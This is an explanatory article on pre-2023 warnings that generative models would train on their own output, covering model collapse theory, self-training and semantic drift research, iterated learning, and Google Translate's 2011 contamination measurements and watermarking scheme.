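# Warnings before 2023 that AI models would be trained on their own output

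## How a model comes to train on its own output, and what counts as a forecast

Generative AI models, which write text or draw pictures on request, learn by imitating very large collections of examples. Their developers take most of these examples from the public web and have generally assumed that people made them. In 2023, several research groups showed that a model can get worse when it learns from the output of earlier models, an effect now called model collapse. Other people had already raised the possibility, some more than a decade earlier. How much credit they deserve depends on exactly what they said, because a remark can fit later events without being a prediction of them.

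By December 2022 the assumption was visibly weakening. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November, describing it as an early demo (quoted in Willison 2025). Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, soon posted thousands of ChatGPT's answers. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators banned these answers because the volunteers who check answers could not keep up. OpenAI's image generator was already producing more than 2 million images a day in September, according to the company's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and more than 4 million a day by early November, according to its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Those figures count all images made, many of which will never have reached a public page.

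### The loop in four steps

1. Scrape. Developers download public pages in bulk. Many start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how one team built a collection of billions of captioned images this way, taking each picture along with the short description in the page's code and discarding English pairs in which the two matched poorly. That check tests whether a caption fits a picture. It does not test whether a person made the picture, and a generated image posted with its prompt as the caption would probably pass.

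2. Train. The developers adjust a model until its output resembles the collection statistically. It learns common patterns well and rare ones badly, because it has few examples of them.

3. Publish. People use the model and post some of what it produces, often without saying where it came from. They tend to keep the best-looking results, and developers often tune their models towards polished, typical output, so what reaches the web is already narrower than what the model could have made.

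4. Scrape again. Months or years later, developers build the next training set. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, went through the published training records of three families of language models (Llama, GPT and Phi) and concluded that developers reuse older data and top it up with newer material from the web. Some of that newer material now comes from step 3. The usual word for machine-made material in data that developers take to be human is contamination.

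This can happen without anyone intending it, but it stops if any step fails. For example, people may keep the output private, or a developer may recognise it and throw it out.

The feedback loop is also slow. The model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022), so its training data could not have included anything ChatGPT wrote. The first model that text could harm was a successor. Generated images, however, had already begun to enter training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports pictures from at least four earlier generators in LAION-5B, a dataset then used to train popular image models. The paper gives examples but no overall share, so it establishes that the dataset was contaminated but not that there was enough contamination to matter.

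### Three routes back into the data

A model's influence can return to training data by three different routes, and old statements on the subject often concern only one of them.

The simplest case is a model that learns from its own output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, note that Google researchers had worried about their translation system learning from its own translations on the web. The researchers had begun to watermark its output by hiding a statistical pattern in it that they could recognise later. A developer can do this, or keep a record of the text, because its own system produced it. Some developers also train a model on its own output deliberately, which is called self-training. They know which examples the model made and can select among them, unlike developers who collect such text by accident.

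A model can also learn from the output of another developer's model, in which case its own developer has no records to consult. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (December 2022), the paper on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, describes a real case. The researchers collected audio with transcripts from the web and found that many of the transcripts came from other speech recognisers. They wrote rules to detect these transcripts from signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas, but later inspection still found machine captions that the rules had missed. The effects are also more mixed than when a model trains on its own output. Vu and colleagues argue that a model may learn things from a rival's output that its own training data lacked, while the models as a group grow more alike.

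On the third route, a model makes a prediction, people act on it, and developers train the next model on what the people did. No machine-made text or image enters the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this setting, calling a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts online recommendations, which tend to come true because users click on whatever ranks highly, with traffic predictions, which can prove wrong when drivers crowd onto the recommended road.

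Hardt's simplest model shows how such a loop can settle down or run away. Suppose a video site predicts how long visitors will watch a video and gives prominence to videos with high predictions. Let *q* stand for the video's quality and *p* for the current prediction, and suppose that average watch time comes out as

α*q* + β*p*,

where α is the pull of quality and β the pull of the prediction itself. When the site retrains, this sum becomes the new prediction. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a first prediction of zero, successive predictions are *q*, 1.5*q*, 1.75*q* and so on towards 2*q*. The site ends up with a stable and accurate prediction, and with twice the watch time that quality alone would have produced. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty that holds them down.

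The distinction affects which remedies work. A perfect filter for machine-made material would stop a language model from training on its own output or a rival's, but it would not help the video site, where every record is of a real person watching a real video. So a researcher who described runaway recommendations in, say, 2018 had identified a closely related problem but had not predicted the one with generated text.

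### What the 2023 papers named, and two assumptions behind it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of a paper first circulated in 2023, defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In the early stage, the model loses the tails of the distribution, or rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Rare cases go first because a finite sample can easily miss them. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the phrases a model produces, a training set of a thousand phrases drawn from that model has about a 37% chance of not containing it, which would leave the next model no example to learn from. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*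 (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that in simple models of this kind, the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

In that example the new data replace the old, so each model trains only on its predecessor's output and no original data remain to correct mistakes. Under accumulation, generated data are added to the human data and nothing is removed. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for a chain of simple linear models. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. With accumulation, the batch that arrives in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool and adds only 1/*i*² of that amount. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, stays below 1.65 times the first round's error however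 long the chain. If the training set grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the error still rises without limit, though very slowly, so size alone does not explain the result.

Replacement is less realistic than accumulation, as some of the people who used it acknowledged. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, called it a worst case chosen to amplify the effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under further mathematical conditions, and developers with limited computing power train on a sample of the pool, in which the human share may keep shrinking. Rare cases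 can also be lost while average error stays limited, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect such losses even under realistic conditions. Anyone who assumes replacement will therefore expect ruin, while accumulation suggests milder and more uneven damage. An early statement that omits this assumption is hard to compare with what happened.

### Warnings, conditional predictions and forecasts

Six questions help to sort the early statements. Two of them settle whether a statement is about this subject at all.

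- Does it name a mechanism? "AI will ruin the internet" does not. "Models will learn from pages that models wrote, and repeat their mistakes" does.
- Does it say that training data will suffer, and not only readers? Stack Overflow's moderators objected that wrong answers were swamping the people who checked them. Developers do train language models on text from sites of this kind, so the moderators were in effect protecting a source of training data, but that was not the reason they gave. Their ban is evidence of contamination on its way, and it is not a prediction of a data feedback loop, in which a model's outputs enter the data that it or a later model learns from.

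The other four concern how much the speaker has committed to.

- Does it state conditions, such as the share of generated data or whether the human data stay in the pool?
- Does it name a measurable quantity? "Models will degrade" is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and describe a case in which two teams looked at the same curve, where error rose for a few generations and then levelled off. One team called it collapse, because error had risen. The other called it collapse avoided, because error had stopped rising.
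- Does it give a date, or at least a number of model generations? In the simplest mathematical setting, with replacement, total collapse is certain. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with a web-sized dataset it would take trillions of generations, so "models will eventually collapse" can be a theorem and still be no reason for anyone to change their plans.
- Does it give a probability? "Could" and "may" are compatible with 2% and with 90%.

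A warning is a claim that something harmful may happen, and its author commits to very little on these last four points. An invented example from late 2022 might read, "Machine-written text is flooding the web and could spoil the data that future language models need." It names a mechanism and concerns training data, so it is a relevant warning and possibly a perceptive one. It is also very hard to refute, because if later models are fine, its author can say that the danger has not arrived yet.

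A conditional prediction is a claim that a stated effect follows if stated conditions hold. An example is "If a developer trains each new translation model only on sentences that the previous model translated, the fifth model will score at least two BLEU points below the first." BLEU scores machine translation by its overlap with human reference translations, and higher is better. This prediction gives no date and doesn't include a claim that any developer will train models this way.

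A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough for a later observer to tell whether it came true. For example, someone might give a 70% probability that by the end of 2025, more than 10% of the English pages in Common Crawl's latest snapshot will consist mainly of text from language models, according to a detector with a published error rate. The detector is needed because, without an agreed way to recognise machine text, two observers could examine the same snapshot and disagree. A forecast needs at least a date and a measurable quantity. A probability is optional but useful, because it lets an observer grade the forecaster's confidence as well as whether they were right. This example covers only contamination; whether a model trained on that snapshot would be any worse is a separate claim, and the same person might be wrong about it.

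Conditional predictions should not be treated as failed forecasts. They have an advantage, which is that researchers can test them by creating the conditions in a laboratory instead of waiting for the future. Taori and Hashimoto's main theorem is a conditional prediction. It gives a limit on how far a model's bias can grow, given the mix of human-labelled and model-labelled examples that arrives in each round, and it specifies no date. They could therefore test its implications by experiment in 2022 without knowing what the web would look like in 2025.

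People can also use a conditional prediction to prevent the harm it describes. The Whisper team cited earlier research showing that training on a mixture of human and machine-made data can damage a translation system, and filtered its transcripts for that reason. If such filtering works, the harm does not occur. An unconditional forecast of the harm would then be false, but the conditional one would not be refuted.

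Separating the two claims also makes the overall probability easier to calculate. Suppose somebody in 2022 was 90% sure that training on nothing but generated text would ruin a model, and thought there was a 30% chance that a leading developer would ever train that way. They should have put the chance of a leading developer ruining a model this way at 27%. Most of their doubt would have been about what developers would do, and an expert in statistics has no special authority on that question.

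A conditional prediction can be impossible to disprove if its condition is vague. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that without "enough fresh real data" in each generation, future models are doomed to lose quality or diversity. Unless "enough" is given a number, any result fits this claim, because a model that stays healthy can be said to have had enough real data and one that deteriorates can be said to have had too little. A number would allow an experiment or a later training run to contradict the claim.

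## Self-training, semantic drift and iterated learning, 1995–2020

By the 1990s, researchers were deliberately training models on the models' own output, mainly because human labels are expensive. They learned a good deal about when this works and when it fails. In most of their experiments, people supplied the sentences or photographs and the model produced only the labels. This feedback loop can go wrong, but it is milder than the one on the web, where a model may produce the whole example.

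### Growing a training set from 188 examples

In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) wanted a program that could identify which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant. "Plant", for example, can mean a living thing or a factory. He had 7,538 unlabelled uses of "plant" in ordinary text, and used a method known as bootstrapping.

1. Choose a telltale neighbouring word for each sense. Yarowsky chose "life" and "manufacturing", which labelled 82 uses as living plants and 106 as factories. The other 7,350, or 98%, stayed unlabelled.
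2. Train a classifier on those 188 examples. It picks up further clues, such as "animal" nearby for the living sense and "equipment" for the factory.
3. Apply the classifier to all the uses, and add to the training set those that it labels with a probability above some threshold.
4. Retrain on the larger set, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Within a few rounds, machine-made labels can far outnumber the original 188 labels. Yet the method was more than 96% accurate, about the same as programs trained on hand-labelled text. By the end, more useful clues such as "plant growth" and "car" had replaced "life" and "manufacturing" at the top of the list.

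Yarowsky also checked each label against the rest of the document, since writers rarely use a word in more than one sense within a document. In the 37,232 examples he had hand-labelled over three years, a repeated word took its document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. If the classifier labelled three uses of "plant" in an article as living things and a fourth as a factory, the program could change the fourth. Labels could also be revised later, so a few misleading seed examples did not necessarily ruin the result. A data feedback loop can therefore avoid amplifying its errors if something outside the loop can correct them.

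### Semantic drift

Bootstrapping is less reliable when a program uses it to build lists of words. Suppose the program starts with a few women's first names. It finds phrases in which those names occur, uses the phrases to find more names, and repeats the process. It then adds "Iris" and "Rose". Both are women's names, but they also occur in phrases about gardens, and the program uses those phrases to add "tulip". After a few more rounds, the list of names starts to turn into a list of flowers.

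Curran, Murphy and Scholz named this failure semantic drift in 2007. An ambiguous entry is enough to start it, even if no entry is false. The program compares new candidates with its current list, not with what its user originally meant, so each later step looks reasonable given that list.

Their remedy was to build several lists at once and allow each word on only one. If a list of flowers were built alongside the list of names, "tulip" would go on the flower list first and so be kept off the list of names. The flower list would also help to show which phrases belong to gardening. Murphy and Curran examined the method's strengths and limits in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, using five-word sequences that Google had compiled from the web. The method requires someone to guess in advance where a list is likely to drift and to supply seeds for the competing category.

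### More data and a worse classifier

At a 2001 competition on learning from partly labelled data, held with a leading machine-learning conference, the organisers required entrants to beat ordinary supervised learning in most cases, but the results fell short of that. Many researchers had expected unlabelled examples to be harmless at worst.

Cozman and colleagues proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (2003) that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's errors even where more labelled data would reduce them. Their result concerns generative classifiers, which model how each class produces its examples and then pick the class most likely to have produced a new one. A common way to train such a classifier on unlabelled data is to have it predict the labels, refit it to those predictions, and repeat.

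Cozman's work had already shown the previous year that the trouble arises when the classifier's assumptions are wrong. For example, a program might sort news into sport and politics, assuming that each class forms a single cluster of similar articles. If the articles fall more naturally into long features and short reports, a few hundred human labels will keep the program sorting by topic. But a million unlabelled articles can outweigh those labels, and the program then learns to sort by length. Adding more unlabelled articles does not help, because the error is a bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

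### Confirmation bias, and when self-training helps

The same problem reappeared in neural networks, where researchers called it confirmation bias. In pseudo-labelling, a network predicts labels for unlabelled images and then trains on its predictions. If it fits wrong predictions, it becomes more certain of them and harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) adopted the existing term in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

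They measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. The network was given true labels for only 500 or 4,000 of them and predicted the rest, updating its predictions after each pass through the data. They tried two remedies. One, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which makes its predictions less confident. The other guarantees at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. The error rates on held-out images were as follows.

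| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the true labels had test errors of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because those networks were also trained with extra image distortions and other aids, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labelling increased the error with 500 labels and greatly reduced it with 4,000.

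The second remedy, repeating the true labels more often, bears on the later argument about the web. With 500 true labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains one on average. Repeating them adds no information, yet it cut the error by a third without mixup and by more than half with it. The error therefore depended on how much weight the human labels carried in each step of training, as well as how many there were. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) later confirmed that the bias gets worse as labels get scarcer, and found that accurate pseudo-labels help most early in training, when the network is most likely to settle on wrong ones.

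Self-training tends to help when the model is already fairly accurate, when human labels keep enough weight, and when other evidence can expose mistakes. These conditions are not unusual. Arazo and colleagues eventually reduced the test error with 500 labels to 8.8%, lower than any other method they compared on the same network.

### Self-distillation: improvement, then collapse

Those experiments kept the human labels in the training set. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied the effect of removing them. In self-distillation, a developer trains a model, replaces every training label with the model's own prediction, and trains a new model of the same design on the relabeled data. Other researchers had been surprised to find that the second model was often better than the first, although it had received no new information.

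Mobahi and colleagues analysed a simple version in which the model is a curve fitted to noisy points. The learner finds the smoothest curve whose mean squared error is at most a tolerance ε. It then moves each point onto the curve and fits again with the same tolerance.

Such a curve is a weighted sum of basic shapes, some smooth and some wiggly. Each shape *j* has a positive number *d*ⱼ, which is large for smooth shapes, and one round of fitting multiplies the part of the targets that lies along that shape by

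*d*ⱼ / (*d*ⱼ + *c*),

where *c* is a positive number that depends on the tolerance and the current targets. Suppose *c* is 0.1. A smooth shape with *d* = 1 keeps 91% of its size in each round, and a wiggly one with *d* = 0.1 keeps 50%. After five rounds they have 62% and 3% left. (In the real procedure *c* changes from round to round and tends to rise, so the losses speed up.)

At first this is useful, because much of the wiggliness is noise. Such a preference for simple solutions is called regularisation, and each round strengthens it. But the factor is below 1 for every shape, so the targets keep shrinking. Once their mean square is no larger than ε, a flat line at zero lies within the tolerance. No curve is smoother, so the learner returns it, and every later round also returns zero.

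Mobahi and colleagues also proved a minimum number of rounds before this can happen:

(*r* − 1) / κ,

where *r* is the typical size of the original targets divided by √ε, and κ is the largest *d* divided by the smallest. If *r* is 10 and κ is 3, the learner can count on three rounds. The actual collapse may come much later. A tighter tolerance postpones it, and with a tolerance of exactly zero it never comes, because each model reproduces its targets perfectly and nothing changes.

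Their worked example used 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth model. They also ran more than ten rounds on image-recognition networks, using CIFAR-10 and a similar collection with 100 classes, and accuracy on new images rose and then fell. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds, which probably explains why they reported only the improvement.

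The networks got worse but did not collapse to zero, so the experiments support the predicted decline more than the predicted collapse. The theorem assumes squared error and a kind of model that very wide neural networks only approximate. Still, it is an unusually complete conditional prediction because it gives the conditions, the quantity that shrinks, and a figure for the number of rounds.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

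Self-distillation keeps the original inputs and replaces only the labels. A generative model has to produce all of the data, and its random sampling causes a separate loss. Textbook statistics are enough to explain the simplest case.

Take a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². Draw *n* samples from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. The new curve's mean is the average of the samples, and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean. Then discard the samples, draw *n* new ones from the new curve, and repeat.

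The average of the samples is always at least as close to them, in squared distance, as the true mean is. Distances measured from it are therefore a little too small, and the expected variance of the new curve is

σ² − σ²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*)σ².

The expected variance shrinks by the same factor each generation, so after *t* generations it is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗσ². After 100 generations, it is about 37% of the original with 100 samples per generation and about 90% with 1,000.

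The average variance across chains is higher than the typical chain's because a few chains keep a wide spread by chance. The median chain with 100 samples has only about 13% of its variance left. Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant, but the median chain still falls to about 36%. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 96%.

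The mean also shifts at random in each generation, with an expected squared shift of one *n*th of the current variance. Over 100 generations with 100 samples each, the expected squared shifts add up to about 63% of the original variance, which is exactly the variance the curve is expected to lose. The chain tends towards a narrow spike in a random place, typically some distance from the true mean.

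Rare cases are lost fastest. In the original curve, about one sample in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre stays the same, only about one in 1,000 lies that far out. This loss occurs even though the learner correctly follows a standard method in every generation.

### Generative replay

Some researchers built a loop like this into useful systems. In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, a neural network tends to forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Developers can counter this by retraining the network on the old data, but storage limits or privacy rules may prevent them from keeping it. In generative replay, the developer instead trains a generative model alongside the main network. When a new task arrives, the generator produces imitations of the old data, and both networks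 train on these together with the real data for the new task.

The generator therefore learns the older tasks from its predecessor's samples. By the tenth task, the first task's data have gone through nine rounds of sampling and refitting. If a task were as simple as the Gaussian above, about 91% of the variance would remain on average with 100 samples per round, and 99% with 1,000. Real generators also blur or distort what they copy, and drawing more samples does not prevent that.

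Developers accept the loss because the network would otherwise forget the old task altogether. If they have kept a few real examples, they can also test the network on the old tasks. Generative replay shows that training models on other models' output can be a sensible engineering choice when the chain is short and someone monitors it.

### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists studied the same structure in human language. Children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, forming a long chain of learners, and the field calls this process iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked which languages such a chain produces in the long run.

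Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing anything. The prior stands for whatever makes some languages easier to acquire than others, including a limited memory, and need not be an inborn belief about language. The learner hears some sentences and multiplies the prior probability of each language by the probability that its speakers would produce those sentences. These products, rescaled to sum to 1, are the posterior probabilities. The learner picks one language at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner.

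Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The influence of the first learner's data fades because they enter the chain only once, while the prior affects learning in every generation. More data per generation slows the convergence but does not change the result.

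Their smallest example has two languages that apply a word to different sets of objects. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, each learner hears about one object, and the prior probability of language A is 60%. If the chain starts with a speaker of language B, then by their formulas the next four learners speak A with probabilities of about 36%, 50%, 56% and 58%, and later learners approach 60%. If it starts with a speaker of A, the probability falls toward 60%.

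The result changes if each learner picks the most probable language instead of choosing at random. In the same example, the chain then settles at about 95% for language A, although the learners prefer A only mildly. Any prior for A from just over 50% to just under 95% gives the same figure. This variant is closer to machine learning because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, the usual way of training neural networks can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis. It also resembles the loss of rare cases in model collapse, because the less favoured language nearly disappears even though every learner considers it quite plausible.

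Psychologists tested the idea on 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned to predict the height of a matching vertical bar, with feedback after each of 50 attempts. The student then made 50 predictions without feedback, and these became the training examples for the next student, who did not know where they came from. The first student in each chain learned from pairs in which height rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shaped curve, or was random.

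Earlier experiments had shown that people find the rising straight line easiest to learn. After nine students, 28 of the 32 chains had reached it. Eight of those had started with it, so the better evidence is that 20 of the other 24 reached it, including most of those that began with random pairs. Three chains settled on a falling line and one did not settle. Nine generations are too few to show that the final mix matches people's prior exactly, but they were enough to erase the original rule in most chains.

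The theorem depends on conditions that matter for any comparison with the web. All learners share the same prior, and each learns only from the previous generation, so new data completely replaces old data. The chain must also be able to move between any two languages. If it can get stuck in one, the starting point may permanently affect the outcome. The Gaussian chain behaves rather like a stuck one, since a curve that has become very narrow has almost no chance of widening again. Griffiths and Kalish mention existing statistical methods for learners who hear several past generations, which is closer to accumulating data, but do not work out that case. Later researchers found that when what people talk about affects what they say, the outcome reflects the structure of the world as well as the learners' biases.

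### How far these results reached

None of these authors set out to study training data scraped from the web. Mobahi and colleagues proposed other measures of error and other kinds of regularisation as next steps, and Arazo and colleagues suggested larger datasets and classes of unequal size. Griffiths and Kalish were trying to explain why human languages have so much in common. Murphy and Curran did use text from the web, but the loop ran inside their own program, and nobody else used the drifting lists as training data.

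This work therefore contained conditional predictions and much of the mathematics, but no warning about the web. Such a warning would also have required claims about what people would publish and what developers would collect. Both had become practical concerns by 2011 in machine translation, where researchers also deliberately trained systems on machine-made translations.

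## Google Translate and its own translations on the web, 2011–2014

In 2011 Google Translate learned from parallel text, meaning documents that exist in two languages. A program matched up the sentences and counted which phrases tended to correspond. This approach, called statistical machine translation, needs a lot of parallel text. Bodies such as the European Parliament and the United Nations publish it for only some languages, so Google's researchers looked for more on the web.

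*Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation* (Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to find pages that are translations of each other. The researchers' program translated every page into English with a basic system, then looked for pages in different languages whose English versions shared unusual five-word sequences. It kept pairs in which each page was the other's best match. From 2.5 billion pages in six languages, it extracted about 272 million words of Czech, ten times as much as the researchers had started with. With this extra text, their Czech-to-English system scored 23.3 BLEU points on a set of news articles, up from 16.5.

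The program checked that two pages matched, but not whether a person or a machine had translated them. If a shopkeeper ran an English page through Google Translate and posted the Hindi result, the program could collect the pair as an example of good translation. It may even have been more likely to collect such pairs, because a literal machine translation, when translated back into English, probably resembles the original more closely than a freer human translation does.

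At least one outsider had noticed the general problem, probably in 2010. A reader of the language blog Languagehat commented on its post *Google Translate* that the service worked well because it drew on human translations, and asked what would happen as more of the translations it drew on came from the service itself.

### The stated worry and the measurement

In July 2011, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues wrote in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* that machine output was contaminating the pool of human data on the web. Programs that learned from the web might then learn from their own output, "reinforcing the errors committed by earlier versions of the algorithm". Four of the five authors worked at Google, and the paper lists Google Translate among the services that increased this risk.

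They also estimated the size of the problem. They collected pairs of matching documents with the mining program and searched the code of each page for plug-ins that translate a site and publish the result. For three languages paired with English, the share of the mined text from pages with such plug-ins was very high:

- Tagalog, 50.6%
- Hindi, 44.5%
- Galician, 41.9%

These are the three highest shares. Venugopal and colleagues give no average and no figures for larger languages such as French, which had many more human translations. As the researchers point out, the percentages describe mined parallel text, not everything written in Tagalog or Hindi on the web. Most Hindi pages are not translations, and the mining program would have excluded them.

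The method could undercount or overcount machine-translated text. It missed translations pasted into a page by hand, since no plug-in would appear in the code, and a page with a plug-in might contain some text that a person had written or corrected. The count also did not separate Google's translations from those of Microsoft's Bing or of free translation software. It is therefore good evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much of the text Google Translate had produced.

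Still, the researchers trained translation systems on mined text, so it was the right text to examine. Without filtering, about half of the mined Tagalog pairs a developer trained on would have been machine translations.

### How the watermark worked

Venugopal and colleagues designed a watermark to keep Google's translations out of later training sets. It relies on most sentences having several acceptable translations.

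1. Generate alternatives. For each sentence, the system produces a ranked list of candidate translations. The researchers used 100.
2. Turn each candidate into bits. A secret hash function converts the candidate into a string of 0s and 1s. The bits look like coin tosses, but the same text always gives the same bits.
3. Choose a candidate with more 1s. The user receives an ordinary translation and never sees the alternatives.
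4. Test documents later. When Google finds a document on the web, it hashes the sentences, joins the bits together and counts the 1s. In text that nobody has watermarked, about half the bits should be 1s.

The last step is a standard binomial test. If a document gives *n* bits and *x* of them are 1s, the probability that ordinary text would have at least that many is

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed over *i* from *x* to *n*,

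where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* bits out of *n*. If this probability is below 5%, Google treats the document as its own.

The test needs whole documents, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each candidate translation gives a single bit and the system chooses between two candidates per sentence. It can choose a 1 unless both bits are 0, so 75% of its choices will be 1s. A watermarked document of 20 sentences will have about 15 of them. Ordinary text of that length has 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so the test flags any document that does. Some watermarked documents will have fewer than 15 by chance, so the test would catch only 62% of them at this length. With 40 sentences it would catch about 95%.

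The obvious danger is that the candidate with the most 1s is a bad translation. To limit this, the researchers scored each candidate as

λ × gain − (1 − λ) × loss,

where the gain is the strength of the watermark, the loss is how much worse the system rates the candidate than its first choice, and λ sets the balance. If one translation is clearly best, the system keeps it. If several are nearly tied, it can choose among them for their bits.

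The researchers set 0.2 BLEU points as the largest acceptable loss of quality. Within that limit, the test detected 85% of watermarked French, weighted by the number of words, and more than 90% of watermarked Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A cruder version, which took whichever of the top two candidates had the stronger signal, detected almost 90% of the French but lowered quality by about 0.4 points.

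### Edited text and false alarms

People often tidy a translation before publishing it. If the system hashes whole sentences, changing a single word scrambles all the bits for that sentence. The researchers instead hashed every run of three, four or five consecutive words separately. A 20-word sentence has 51 such runs, and a word in the middle belongs to 12 of them, so replacing it leaves the other 39 unchanged.

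Shorter runs of words would survive editing even better, but common words and phrases recur often and give the same bits each time. If the bits for "the" were mostly 1s, a lot of unwatermarked English would look watermarked. Runs of three to five words repeat less often, which largely avoided this problem.

The change had a cost. For French, recall (the share of watermarked text that the test caught) fell from 85% to 77% at the same loss of quality. The share of ordinary text that the test wrongly flagged also changed:

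| Translation from English into | Hashing whole sentences | Hashing runs of 3–5 words |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| French | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Elsewhere, Venugopal and colleagues give 4.7% for the edit-resistant French version. They expected this version to withstand editing, but they did not test any watermarked text after editing it.

Even with these rates, the filter would have been useful. If a collection were half human text and half watermarked translation, filtering at the edit-resistant French rates would remove 77% of the machine text and 7.5% of the human text, leaving a collection that was about one-fifth machine text. Losing 7.5% of the human translation would be a significant loss for a language that had little to start with, but the filtering would probably still be worthwhile.

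That calculation assumes that all the machine text carries Google's watermark, but the test could not find translations published before the watermark existed or those from other companies. That September, in *MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis (2011) called the web "polluted" with machine translation, warned that training on such text could lower a system's quality, and built a filter for machine-translated text in general. Two of them worked at Microsoft, so the concern was not limited to Google.

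### Why Google restricted its Translate API

Two months before the watermarking paper appeared, Google announced that it would close its Translate API, a free service that let other people's software send text to Google and receive translations. Many journalists and bloggers came to believe that Google was protecting its training data, though Google did not give that reason.

In *Spring cleaning for some of our APIs*, the announcement of 26 May 2011, Feldman listed the Translate API with many others and explained in general terms that Google retires such services to free up resources. On the API's own page, Google blamed "the substantial economic burden caused by extensive abuse" and set 1 December as the closing date, but did not explain what the abuse was.

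Dion Wiggins, head of the translation-technology company Asia Online, attributed the shutdown of the Google Translate API to problems with training data. In *Analysis of the Shutdown Announcements of the Google Translate API* (2011), he argued that the API cost Google very little to run compared with search or YouTube, so the burden had to come from something else. He wrote that website owners were publishing unedited translations in bulk, and that Google's crawlers were collecting them for both its search engine and its translation system. He described this as Google "polluting its own drinking water", and argued that bad patterns would gain statistical weight and translations could get worse as the data grew.

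Wiggins inferred all this from outside the company. He also noticed that the phrase "substantial economic burden" appeared in the API's terms of use. Google had promised to make reasonable efforts to keep a retired service running for three years, but could stop at once if the service might create such a burden. Google may therefore have chosen the words for their legal effect, which makes them poor evidence of its motives.

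The journalist James Fallows brought the idea to a larger audience in *The Atlantic*. In a passage quoted in Languagehat's *Machine Translation Foils Google*, he explained that as machine translations multiplied on the web, good translations would make up a smaller share of what computers could learn from. Mother Jones' *Spammers Ruin Yet Another Cool Thing* (2011) reprinted Wiggins's conclusion, while *An “Economic Burden” Google Can No Longer Bear?* (2011) was more cautious, calling the explanation a "rumored truth" and adding "if true".

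John Cowan, a former Google employee, rejected this explanation in a comment on Languagehat's post. He thought the API was too expensive because Google was chronically short of computing capacity. He also thought Google Translate's output could not directly corrupt its input, because people had selected and translated its source texts. He may have been right about the cost. His second point fits the official documents on which Uszkoreit and colleagues had trained their basic system, but not the billions of pages they then mined. It is also hard to reconcile with the plug-in figures published that summer.

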